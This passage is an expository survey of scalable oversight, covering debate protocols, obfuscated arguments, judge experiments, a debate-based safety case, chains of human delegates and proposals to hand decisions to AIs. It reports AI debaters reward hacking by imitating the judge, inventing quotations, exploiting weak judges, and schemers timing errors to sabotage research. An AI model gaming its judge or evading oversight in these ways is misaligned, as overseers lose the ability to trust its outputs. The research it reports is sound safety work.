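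Each extra round doubles the length of the argument the judge can handle, so 300 rounds would cover more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. Irving and colleagues analyze this using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with one that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. This judge can settle the problems in a class called P on its own, and those in a class called NP if an AI shows it solutions to check. Each exchange of argument and objection takes it up another level. If the number of exchanges can also grow polynomially and the debaters play perfectly, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

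"AI Safety via Debate" calls this an analogy, since nobody expects to train AIs that can solve every problem in PSPACE. The analogy also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. That assumption hardly matters in the ledger example, because Bob can add up half a million transactions and find out which half is wrong.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on trials in which people debated physics questions. Dishonest debaters found tricks, such as saying something ambiguous and later choosing whichever meaning suited them, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. A rule called *cross-examination* lets an opponent question a saved copy of the debater who made the statement, and the copy doesn't know where the debate went next. But the researchers found no rule that stopped what they called *obfuscated arguments*.

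An obfuscated argument is a long argument containing a fatal mistake, but neither debater knows where the mistake is. To build one, the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. She argues that the subclaim is true and supports her answer, then repeats this with other subclaims. If her answer is wrong and she uses ten such subclaims, the chance that all of them are true is about one in a thousand, assuming they are independent, so at least one is almost certainly false, but neither debater knows which.

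Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test proves that it has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater who says it has none can choose a number X and claim that there is no factor below X and none above it. At least one of those claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number. Halving worked for the ledger because Bob always knew which half to choose, and here he doesn't. A judge might learn to distrust this kind of argument, but Barnes and Christiano found no similar way to recognize the obfuscated arguments about physics.

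The judge checks some steps of a complicated argument and finds no mistake. One debater says the argument is sound, and the other says there must be a mistake somewhere. She would see much the same thing whether the critic was right or lying. If one of the argument's 1,000 steps is wrong, she has a 5% chance of finding it by checking 50 at random. If she always sides with the critic in such cases, she will reject long arguments that are sound, and if she always sides with the arguer, she will accept flawed ones.

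Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check at every step. This is a serious problem for an owner whose AI manager learned its job from data. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may be reliable only for arguments that are small relative to the computation used in training, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to overturn them. They think many important decisions have no such argument.

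### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by making the arguer show all her work. In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the AI manager wrote a 10,000-page case for the factory, a second AI would read all of it and pick out one line for the owner to check.

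"Doubly efficient" means that neither the honest debater nor the judge has to do an unreasonable amount of work. The honest debater's work grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps in the argument, while the number of human judgements stays constant. The theorem guarantees that the honest side wins even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power.

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so a second theorem allows for judgements that vary at random. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she excludes a study as badly flawed. She must state the probability that a human rater would agree, say 3/4. If Bob objects, a group of raters judges the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 3/4.

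This version assumes a limit on how much small errors add up. If the probabilities of the individual judgements change by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must change by less than K × δ, for some fixed number K. The number of human judgements grows with K², so the method is most useful when K stays small as arguments get longer. Even then, the number of judgements can be constant but large. Taken literally, the written protocol calls for about 20 million human judgements to settle one disputed step when K = 1, although proofs like this usually have very loose constants.

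The bigger limitation is that the AIs must be able to write out their full reasoning so that people could, with enough time, check all of it. An AI that picks the right factory by learned intuition may be unable to do this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some questions. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) pursues the same kind of efficient checking with a single AI and no opponent.

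### Estimating instead of refuting

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to debates that follow one path through a large argument. Alice is the *prover* and Bob the *estimator*. Bob now only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, rather than find the flaw.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim under debate is true.
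2. Alice says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, and Alice earns a reward if they show that his earlier figure was wrong in the direction she named. The bigger the discrepancy, the bigger the reward.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the next claim under debate.
5. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

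Bob loses whatever Alice gains. She also gets an initial reward for agreeing with his first estimate of the answer.

Now suppose Alice supports a bad factory plan with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither AI can tell which. Bob is sure that exactly one subclaim is false, so he can consistently give the plan no chance of being sound and each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. If she does the same at the next level, he is off by about 1 point. Alice gains almost nothing, even though Bob never found the mistake.

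The main theorem has two parts. If Alice is dishonest, some Bob who needs only moderately more computation than she does can keep her average reward low. If she is honest, knows the answers to all the subclaims, and makes a *stable* argument, she can secure a minimum reward against any Bob, however powerful. Therefore, when Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds to it, she answers nearly all questions correctly in any approximate equilibrium.

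Stability limits how much small doubts about the subclaims can affect a conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. Suppose 20 of 30 studies find that a drug works, and the question is whether most studies do. A critic has to overturn 5 of the 20 to remove the majority. If the critic picks those 5 at random, each of the 20 studies has a 1/4 chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ = 4. If the conclusion needed all 20 studies to be right, overturning one at random would be enough, so each would have only a 1/20 chance of being wrong and ρ would be 20.

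Honest Alice needs this stability condition because a dishonest Bob can behave just as the honest Bob did. He can say that one of her ten true subclaims must be false and give each a 90% chance of being true. If the plan needs all ten, she can't show that he is far off on any of them. The protocol therefore still can't distinguish a fragile true argument from an obfuscated false one, and Alice loses with both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail because stability affects only how useful the method is.

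It does make the owner miss some good plans, though. The case for starting with a limited overseer is itself fragile in this sense, because all five of its premises have to hold. That gives ρ = 5 before anyone breaks a premise into parts.

The theorem has other limits:

- **Number of subclaims.** The bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This is 512 for three subclaims and over a billion for ten.
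- **Training signal.** Honesty gains an advantage of about 1/ρ^d in a debate of d rounds. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, developers would need on the order of 1,000 debates to see it. Simple recursive debate with ten subclaims a round would need about 100,000.
- **Finding Bob.** The proof shows that a good Bob exists by a procedure that uses the true answers, so nobody can run it. Ordinary training would have to find him some other way.

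An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three of the researchers found and fixed the error, and the corrected paper is from July 2026.

### What judges do with real debates

All these theorems assume a judge who usually decides correctly when the question is simple enough. Irving and colleagues ran a small test of the game in 2018 with an image classifier as the judge. The debaters saw a handwritten digit and argued about which digit it was by revealing pixels, while the judge saw only those pixels. With six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, it was right 88.9% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 74.4% if the liar didn't have to commit to one false answer at the start.

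In the first experiments with people, short debates about long stories didn't improve the judges' accuracy. *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (Akbir Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested debaters who could read a text that the judge couldn't. Debate helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Zachary Kenton and colleagues, 2024) also tested tasks with no hidden text, where the debaters' only advantage was being more capable. On those tasks, debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer alone.

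Both studies also tested *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an answer and the judge questions it, as when an owner hears only from her own manager. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

Debate looks good in experiments that hide a text from the judge, partly because the debaters can quote what she is missing. An AI whose advantage is better reasoning may have nothing comparable to quote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compared debate with other ways of scoring a stronger model's answers and found that it helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Confirmation Bias* (2026), by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, reanalysed earlier work on simple oversight methods and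 found that the good results were probably due in part to people knowing things that the AIs didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with people. Across five experiments, 507 people judged pairs of opposing statements about ten unfamiliar technologies, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), before and after reading an exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the topic.

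| Judge and format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate followed by a weighted group vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate clearly moved people towards the truth, but guessing would have scored 50%, so their 57.6% is far below what a safety decision needs. When people judged a related statement that the debaters hadn't discussed, the improvement was smaller and not statistically significant. Most AI judges showed no comparable improvement. Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance, but it is worrying because AIs will have to judge most debates if people are too slow or expensive.

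### Training on the judge's verdicts

The AIs in these experiments had not been trained to win debates. Such training can make debaters more honest or better at fooling the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) studied this with difficult mathematics problems. One debater, Alice, wrote a solution, the other, Bob, criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether Alice's final answer was right. The judge gave eight verdicts, and each debater's reward was the share in their favour. If six favoured Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure the results.

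Without Bob, Alice soon learned to cheat by inserting comments that imitated the judge. These appeared in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Her reward kept rising as her accuracy fell, and the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy didn't collapse. Her best accuracy was 72.6% without debate and 77.3% when the researchers trained her on the correct answers. Debate raised it to 74.7%, closing about 45% of that gap.

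More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak. An owner with no answer key can't tell when to stop training, so she needs a method that doesn't get worse if she trains too long. Debate also worked when the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, because training overrode the instruction. They call this a mild test. A scheming AI would have its own reasons to mislead the judge, which a simple instruction doesn't reproduce.

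Bob also learned to cheat. In early trials without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate. The researchers think debate training will probably teach AIs to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. Limiting Bob to 150 words or fewer worked, but it also keeps him from properly explaining a subtle mistake. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. When Alice could reply, her accuracy returned almost to its level with the normal judge.

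Another trial used the correct answers to reward Bob for persuading the judge of the truth, whether Alice was right or wrong. Bob learned slowly, although the same model could learn to recognise correct solutions when trained on that directly. So an AI can recognise the correct answer and still have difficulty convincing a weaker judge of it.

Wells and colleagues (2026) did similar work on easier problems, with a less encouraging result. The AI's accuracy rose, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that the AI could already solve most of the problems before training. They think this is why Wells and colleagues artificially weakened it by limiting the length of its reasoning. Neither study shows what happens when no short calculation can settle who is right.

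### When the judge is wrong in the same way every time

Training averages out a judge's random mistakes, but if the judge consistently rewards the same false answer, a debater who discovers this will keep exploiting it. Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that people might believe whatever they want to hear. They suggested using several judges, selecting the better ones, or training people to judge.

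More judges add little if they share their mistakes, as the copies in an audit team would. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of repeated votes by small Qwen models on one benchmark, and about 0.7 for stronger MiniMax models. A standard formula for correlated votes is

effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

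At a correlation of 0.95, nine votes are worth about 1.05 independent ones. At 0.7 they are worth 1.4.

Discussion among judges can also spread mistakes. When Carro and colleagues had similar judges deliberate, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in an incorrect minority adopted the correct one. This happened even when the correct judges had been more confident. The pattern reversed in diverse groups.

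In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) tries to change the debate so that a limited amount of systematic error can't decide the outcome. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which. Bob may then overwrite the human answers to any questions he chooses, up to that fraction. With unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice wins only if her argument survives the worst set of errors Bob could choose.

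Suppose there are 10,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob may overwrite 100 answers. If Alice's case for a supplier depends on one person's opinion that a certificate is genuine, Bob overwrites that answer and she loses. If she has 300 separate judgements in her favour and needs only a majority of them, Bob can overwrite at most 100, so she still has 200 and wins. As with stability, the method favours conclusions with plenty of independent support.

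It is hard to decide which questions to count when measuring how often people are wrong. They may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters can steer the discussion towards exactly those, which would make errors common in debates. According to UK AISI's post, one can observe which questions trained debaters end up asking, but can only assume how accurately people answer them.

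Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when there are no true answers to compare with. Irving replied that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes provide better answers. Otherwise, he would raise ε until the AI stopped making progress and then lower it a little. He admitted that this isn't a great option, since it bases the safety margin on how high ε can go before progress stops.

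Dai also doubted that many true claims would win under the rule. The questions relevant to one factory could easily be less than 1% of the questions people face, so Bob could overwrite every answer that supports it, and a true plan would lose however much evidence there was. It is also unclear how well the remedy works when the debaters have limited computing power, and Irving hadn't yet combined it with the protocols designed to prevent obfuscation.

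### A safety case for decisions that can be undone

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which considers an AI that does research inside an AI company. One copy answers questions and can't run code. Another works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends back something like a research paper, and then has its memory and surroundings reset.

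A developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the AI to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
2. An AI that plays this well gives wrong answers at most a fraction ε of the time.
3. The error rate stays that low once the AI is in use.
4. Errors at that rate can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim needs *exploration guarantees*, meaning evidence that the AI hasn't avoided strategies that would have earned a high reward. For example, a debater might never try a strong counterargument so that training can't reinforce it. Nobody knows how to obtain such guarantees. One idea is to train a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. UK AISI hopes this will be easier than detecting scheming, because reward is measurable.

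The second claim needs good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments. UK AISI relies on prover-estimator debate to handle obfuscated arguments, and expects getting good human input to be among the hardest parts. The third claim depends on *online training*, which continues while the AI is at work. A debate evaluates every action, and developers regularly retrain the AI on the results, so the AI can't behave well in training and then drift.

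The fourth claim makes this a *low-stakes* setting, where a few decisions can do only a little damage. UK AISI assumes that every remaining error is as harmful as a competent schemer could make it. Suppose the AI takes 200 actions before each reset, and each has an independent 1% chance of being bad. If sabotaging the research takes 20 bad actions, the chance of sabotage is less than one in a trillion. If it takes only one, the chance is 87%. Errors are more dangerous still when the AI can choose when to make them, because it can save them for the decisions that matter most.

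Many of the owner's Monday decisions are low-stakes, such as making a payment she can reclaim or choosing a supplier she can replace. The debt trap was more dangerous because three approvals completed it, and a company doesn't reset every 12 hours.

A handoff isn't a low-stakes setting. Online training works only while someone can still retrain the AI, and a handoff may give that power away. If the owner lets an AI approve its own ten-year plans and it turns out to be untrustworthy, one mistake is enough to do serious harm. She also can't rely on debate for the right verdicts afterwards, because every debate ends in a human judgement and people can't yet judge these questions well. UK AISI's sketch excludes questions that involve value judgements, but much of a handoff involves such questions.

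UK AISI accepts that the third and fourth claims fail in high-stakes settings, and that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably be in such settings. It hopes to extend the method by training the AI on actions it is considering, before it carries any of them out. It also thinks the errors people miss might be the less serious ones. Neither idea is ready to support a safety case.

A more immediate use would be to have AIs do alignment research in low-stakes conditions and use the results to prepare for riskier systems. But *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that this could produce convincing and badly misleading safety assessments even if no AI is scheming. Three of the four researchers had worked on the debate safety case. The paper argues that training concentrates an AI's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to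 notice them. Debate also has no good way yet to combine pieces of evidence that may share a fault. Ten studies that use the same faulty test may look like ten reasons to trust an AI. If the owner then hands over her company because of those studies, a mistake made in a sealed data centre will have consequences she can't undo.

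## The slower process: passing judgement to later, better-informed people

Christiano and colleagues want to rely on people who will know more to answer questions that no debate judge can settle yet. An appendix to their 2021 report describes how an AI could choose tonight's action based on what those people would think of it, even though the person it works for can judge only the next 24 hours.

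### The chain of delegates

The owner can't tell whether the ten-year plan is good. But if her AI manager describes several versions of the owner as she might be tomorrow, she can say which one she would most trust to keep thinking about the plan. She judges them by what happened to them, such as whether they ate or were threatened, rather than by trying to work out what each would do in the long run. She uses narrow elicitation to find out whether these versions really are as the AI predicts.

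In a simple world without chance, the procedure is:

1. The AI considers many possible actions and the worlds they would lead to. Out of everyone in those worlds, the owner picks the person whose decisions she would trust most. Call this person H₁.
2. H₁ picks H₂ from the same set of worlds. Since H₁ doesn't exist yet, the AI predicts her choice.
3. H₂ picks H₃, and so on for a long time.
4. The AI takes the action that it predicts the last delegate would like best.

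The owner would normally delegate to themselves a little later, but could choose someone else, for instance if they were about to die or thought another person would decide more wisely. Two AIs could debate which candidate deserves the owner's trust. The owner could also be a firm or a group of friends instead of one person.

Christiano and colleagues give the example of a door that the AI could lock tonight. H₁ is the owner tomorrow if the AI locks the door, and H₁′ is the owner tomorrow if it doesn't. Today's owner learns that H₁ has eaten and H₁′ has missed a meal, so she picks H₁. She doesn't need to know how locking the door led to that difference.

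The AI next predicts whether H₁ would choose to spend the following morning with an accountant, learning how the company's loan works, or in bed with flu. She chooses the accountant, and the version of her who has had that meeting becomes H₂. If the chain ended there, the AI would lock the door or leave it open according to what H₂ would prefer, and H₂ understands something about the loan that the owner doesn't. After 3,650 such steps, the delegate has had ten years of learning.

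This can work without anyone defining a wise person. Christiano and colleagues compare it to asking an AI for a strawberry. If the AI assembles one atom by atom, people may be unable to say whether the result counts as a strawberry. They would have no such doubt about one from a plant descended, seed by seed, from a plant older than the AI. The researchers hope to check human reflection similarly, by confirming that each delegate developed from the previous one through ordinary steps.

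The procedure is more complicated in the real world, where the owner can only choose between probabilities of various delegates. Someone therefore has to decide how to combine the opinions of all the people H₂ might turn out to be. The AI must also answer questions such as "What would you say next week if I did this now and that on Thursday?" Christiano and colleagues aren't sure this is reasonable to ask, but they point out that any AI that plans far ahead has to consider such possibilities at least implicitly.

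### What has to be true of the AI and the people

The appendix makes four assumptions:

- It is fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while the AI carries out complex plans to gather flexible influence.
- People accept a future in which AIs mostly wait. The AIs do the basics by present moral standards and leave the rest until people have worked out what they want.
- The AI can reason about what people want and what they will say later.
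- The people can reason about their own situation.

For the last two, the standard is reasoning at least as complex as the report's. A capable language model could probably meet it. The standard is harder for the people to meet, because the assumption has to hold for every delegate. If each of 3,650 delegates had an independent 0.1% chance of being unreasonable on the day she chose, there would be a 97% chance of at least one bad choice. The chain therefore needs delegates who can recover from their predecessors' mistakes.

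Christiano and colleagues compare the chain to a bucket brigade, a line of people passing water along by hand. They accept that small errors could send the chain off course, but point out that the same is true of ordinary life. People could also keep growing and learning as cautiously as they did before AI. The three researchers care more about keeping cautious people competitive than about taking decisions out of human hands.

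Small errors in the chain add up to much more when they all push in the same direction. Suppose each daily step shifts the owner's judgement by one unit. After ten years, she will typically be about 60 units from where she should be if the directions are random, but 3,650 units away if they are always the same. If each delegate also corrects 1% of the accumulated error, the total levels off at about 100 units even when every shift is in the same direction.

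The comparison with ordinary life is weakest here, because nobody today chooses tomorrow's self from a million candidates. A search through that many people for the most trustworthy one will also find whoever merely looks most trustworthy, much as the search in the SmartVault finds footage that merely looks good. Christiano and colleagues mention this danger in a footnote and suggest that delegating to a range of people may sometimes be better than delegating to a single favourite.

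### Predicting people who don't exist yet

An AI can't know what people will think after ten years of study, but Christiano and colleagues argue that it needs to know almost nothing about those future opinions. It has to keep people safe, gather influence on their behalf, and use that influence once they have decided what they want. It can safely guess that they won't want to be powerless.

They add that an AI seeking power for itself would face much the same task, because it would have to gather resources for future copies of itself, which would gather more for later copies. An aligned AI could reason the same way, and would additionally need to learn only what people mean by "safe" and how they want to develop. If no AI can plan that far ahead, the aligned one doesn't need to either.

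Wei Dai asked Christiano what this version added to the 2012 indirect normativity proposal. Christiano answered that an AI might be unable to reason about the abstract definition in the earlier proposal. The new version needs only easy predictions about people, along with predictions that any power-seeking AI would have to make anyway.

Dai doubted that the second kind of prediction would be enough, because the chain might lead to someone in a world that the AI considers very unlikely, and an AI can gain power without understanding such worlds. Christiano said he had in mind delegates who closely resemble the people who will actually exist. Very alien delegates scared him, partly because they would be hard to predict and might behave strangely. Using only realistic delegates makes the scheme safer but less ambitious, because the owner can't skip ahead to the wisest person imaginable.

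Dai also asked how the AI would get the last delegate's opinion about tonight's door when she would be busy with her own life. One could put a copy of her in a virtual world and explain the situation, but the copy would know her world wasn't real. Christiano would prefer to ask each delegate only what she wants for her own future. If the AI couldn't give her that because it had gathered too little influence years earlier, this would count against the earlier decision, so the AI would choose differently at the start. The delegate wouldn't need to know that anyone was comparing her world with others.

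Christiano didn't think the strong form of this could work. Suppose the owner realises in the eighth year that buying the factory was a mistake, but she met her husband there. If she admits the mistake, the AI will choose a world in which her present life never happens, so she has a reason to say she is satisfied. He said it wasn't clear how to handle such cases. If delegates generally preferred the world they lived in, the AI would also lose its incentive to gather resources for them.

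### Setting time aside for reflection

The delegates in the 2021 report think about what they want in the course of ordinary life. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a *long reflection*, a period that humanity would devote to that question. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord makes it the second of three phases. People first reduce the risk of extinction and similar catastrophes to a low level and keep it there, then work out what they want, and only then try to achieve it.

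In an interview excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. He considers this a short delay, given that humanity may last for billions of years. Ten thousand years is the same fraction of a billion years as seven hours is of an eighty-year life. Until the debate ended, people would put off irreversible projects such as settling other stars, and would avoid committing to one moral theory or even one way of doing moral philosophy.

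In *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, a 2018 interview by the Future of Life Institute, MacAskill gave AI a limited part in this process. He called it reckless to tell AIs to work out what is right and then do it. He wanted them to supply arguments, and perhaps new kinds of experience, while people made the judgements. He thought authority might pass to AIs gradually over a very long time. He hoped that well-informed people would eventually agree, and said that if they didn't, he would be more inclined to doubt that there was a right answer. He also thought such a well-organised process was very unlikely to happen.

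The economist Robin Hanson opposes holding off irreversible changes during a long reflection. In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021), he argues that such changes are common and usually come from many small choices that push in the same direction. Within a few decades, these choices can add up to a change that is extremely hard to undo. Preventing this for centuries would take far more control than preventing nuclear war, and Hanson thinks any body with that much control would effectively be a world government. Ord, by contrast, hopes that a bare minimum of binding international rules would be enough.

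Hanson also fears that the reflection would never end. People who grew up in an unchanging society devoted to discussing values might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. In a passage Hanson quotes from *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker similarly asks why people would want to stop if they could really carry out a philosophical project together for 10,000 years.

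One reader replied that a long reflection could allow changes that are very hard to reverse, as long as they remain reversible in principle. But people could reverse almost anything short of extinction if they were willing to devote enough resources to it, so this rule would forbid very little.

The chain of delegates avoids Hanson's objection because it doesn't stop the owner or anyone else from changing anything. But the gradual, shared changes Hanson describes can also continue while people deliberate, and some of those changes may close off options that later delegates would have wanted.

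Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, makes a point that applies to both proposals. Leaving moral questions to later people helps most if those people are careful, kind and in control, but in that case most of the worst outcomes have already been avoided. Gloor expects most future suffering to come from situations in which events pass a point of no return and compassionate people never get control, and a good plan for deliberation does little about those situations.

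MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one option among several. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) presents his broader idea of a society on course for an excellent future without knowing what that future will look like. He compares it to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but can tell that a good education will keep options open. Such a society would have wealth, scientific knowledge, little risk of catastrophe, and forms of debate in which better arguments tend to win. The first three are easier to recognise than a correct moral theory, so they suit people who can judge only the near term.

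One person can also reflect alone. *Long reflection reading list* describes a person who runs simulated copies of herself, gives them unfamiliar emotions or a different upbringing, and reads their reports. She may eventually let one of the copies choose her values. This would be much faster than waiting for her future self, but she would have to trust a copy whose experiences she hadn't shared.

### Letting AIs do the deliberating

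*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) rejects the assumption that people should have the last word. The pseudonymous blogger wrote it as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation. The essay argues that AIs could be more virtuous than people, because developers can build them with moral aims, whereas people evolved through a process that had none. AIs could also be more intelligent, and fast enough to keep up with a world that AI is changing quickly.

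Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs that change their values in response to good arguments, and finds it frightening to lock in 21st-century morality. If there are moral truths, these AIs should follow them. Otherwise, they should act like a parliament of the views people would hold after ideal reflection. If half of humanity would end up wanting to maximize total welfare, that view would get half the seats.

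This contradicts what MacAskill said in 2018. Bentham's Bulldog compares people who keep a veto over wiser AIs to an amateur who can overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, and predicts that people would ignore the advice that mattered most. If a superintelligent AI announced that the suffering of wild animals was a moral emergency, most people probably wouldn't care. People accept the corrections they mind least, so the remaining mistakes will be the ones they are most reluctant to fix.

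The prediction about wild animals is plausible, but the chess comparison overlooks that we know Carlsen is good from the results of his games, which even an amateur can read. Moral arguments have no such results, and Bentham's Bulldog admits that ethics may be harder to verify than other subjects. The essay suggests asking professional philosophers whether an AI is better at philosophy than the best humans. But those philosophers would have to recognise reasoning better than their own, which is the same problem the overseer had. An AI trained to impress them might also learn to be persuasive instead of right.

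Bentham's Bulldog proposes a handoff only after AIs have shown that they aren't scheming, are good at philosophy, are willing to revise their values, have stable preferences, and are intelligent enough for the decisions in question. They would also need a record of good decisions with less at stake, such as running a company. As a further safeguard, governments could require the leading AIs from several companies to agree on a plan. This would make it harder for one company to promote its own interests, but Goel and colleagues found that capable models from different developers tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement might be only weak evidence that the plan is good.

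Bentham's Bulldog responds to the worry that people would lose their say by arguing that nearly all future minds may be digital, and that human control could leave those digital minds with no rights. As a compromise, people could keep the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe. An early handoff should ideally be reversible through some legal process. Bentham's Bulldog also points out that people have preserved harmful institutions for very long periods, so human control isn't automatically the more reversible choice.

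The chain of delegates allows this proposal, since any delegate may appoint a machine instead of her future self, but it requires a person to make the appointment. Christiano and colleagues consider this requirement a safeguard, whereas Bentham's Bulldog might expect the delegate to refuse an AI whose conclusions she disliked, even if they were correct.

### When the process overtakes the AI

None of these proposals guarantees that people will end up better informed than the AI. Suppose the AI is eight times as competent as the process, and somebody holds it at that level while the process improves by 50% a year. The process catches up when 1.5ᵗ = 8, which takes just over five years. If the AI also improves, the time needed is

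years = ln(starting gap) / ln(process's yearly growth factor / AI's yearly growth factor)

| AI's yearly improvement | Time until the process catches up |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1 years |
| 25% | 11.4 years |
| 40% | 30.1 years |
| 50% or more | Never |

If the AI doubles its competence every year, it will be about 34 times as competent as the process after five years. Whether people ever catch up depends on how fast the AI and the process each improve. The initial gap affects only how long people have to wait.

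A process that falls further behind can still judge the AI's old plans. With the AI doubling yearly, people could judge tonight's plan in five years, but they would need seven years to judge a plan made in the third year and twelve to judge one made in the tenth. The owner would always be reviewing decisions after she had lived through their consequences.

People could improve faster by learning from the AI, but if that is all they do, they can approach its level without passing it. Suppose they close 20% of the gap each year. If the AI stops improving, they reach about 91% of its competence after ten years. If its competence doubles every year, they never get beyond about a sixth of its level. They will also face different AIs over time. Christiano and colleagues expect people to invent new kinds of AI that need new alignment methods, and leave that problem to future people and the AIs helping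 them.

All these figures represent competence as a single number. That might make sense for how many contracts someone can check in a day, but nobody knows what it would mean to be eight times as wise. The owner may overtake her AI in understanding what she wants from her company and remain far behind it in metallurgy.

A system's competence also depends on how long it has to think. According to Tillman's *Two kinds of test-time scaling* (2026), some AI models keep improving when given far more computing power for a task than they ever used in training. People might overtake an AI that has a minute to answer but still be behind the same AI when it has a month. A fair comparison would therefore give the AI as much time as it could use to prepare a plan.

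Epistemic dominance is a better standard than a score for deciding whether the process has overtaken the AI. The process meets this standard on ten-year plans if someone who knew both its judgement and the AI's on any such plan would follow the process. People could achieve this while remaining slower and less intelligent than the AI, if it truthfully told them everything relevant it knew and they combined that with what they had learned about their own wishes. But if the AI withheld one decisive fact about the factory, the process would not meet the standard, however quickly people were improving.

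Overtaking therefore depends on elicitation at least as much as on growth. Narrow elicitation covers only questions that people already understand, which isn't enough to judge the ten-year plan today. As each delegate learns new concepts, she can ask questions that the previous one couldn't, and the AI's honest answers help her learn more. The chain works if this widens people's understanding faster than the AI's plans come to depend on things people can't yet ask about, but nobody has measured either rate.

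*steven0461's Shortform Feed* raises an objection that would apply even if the AI were perfectly honest. To stabilise the world for a long reflection, an intelligence would have to keep out influences that distort people's thinking and let in those that improve it. An intelligence that could tell the difference would probably understand human values well enough to work out most of the answer without waiting for people to find it.

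Christiano and colleagues require less of their AI, because each delegate decides which influences she wants for the next day. This answers the objection only for influences whose effects she can recognise within a day. If the AI could predict what she would conclude after ten years, she would spend those years learning enough to check its prediction. She might still insist on doing so, because until then she would have only the AI's prediction of what she would think.

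## Buying time: staying safe and competitive while people deliberate

Ten years of study will do the owner little good if competitors bankrupt her company in the third year. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt lists other dangers that could arise in the meantime. Other developers' AIs may turn out to be misaligned, hostile states may attack, terrorists may misuse AI, and AI may make it much harder for people to work out what is true. He also includes some dangers unrelated to AI.

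### Copying what works

Christiano's answer to competition is that the owner's AI can do whatever successful competitors do. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), he supposes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could use an analogous one to gain about as much flexible influence. "Stealing" is a game theory term that here means copying.

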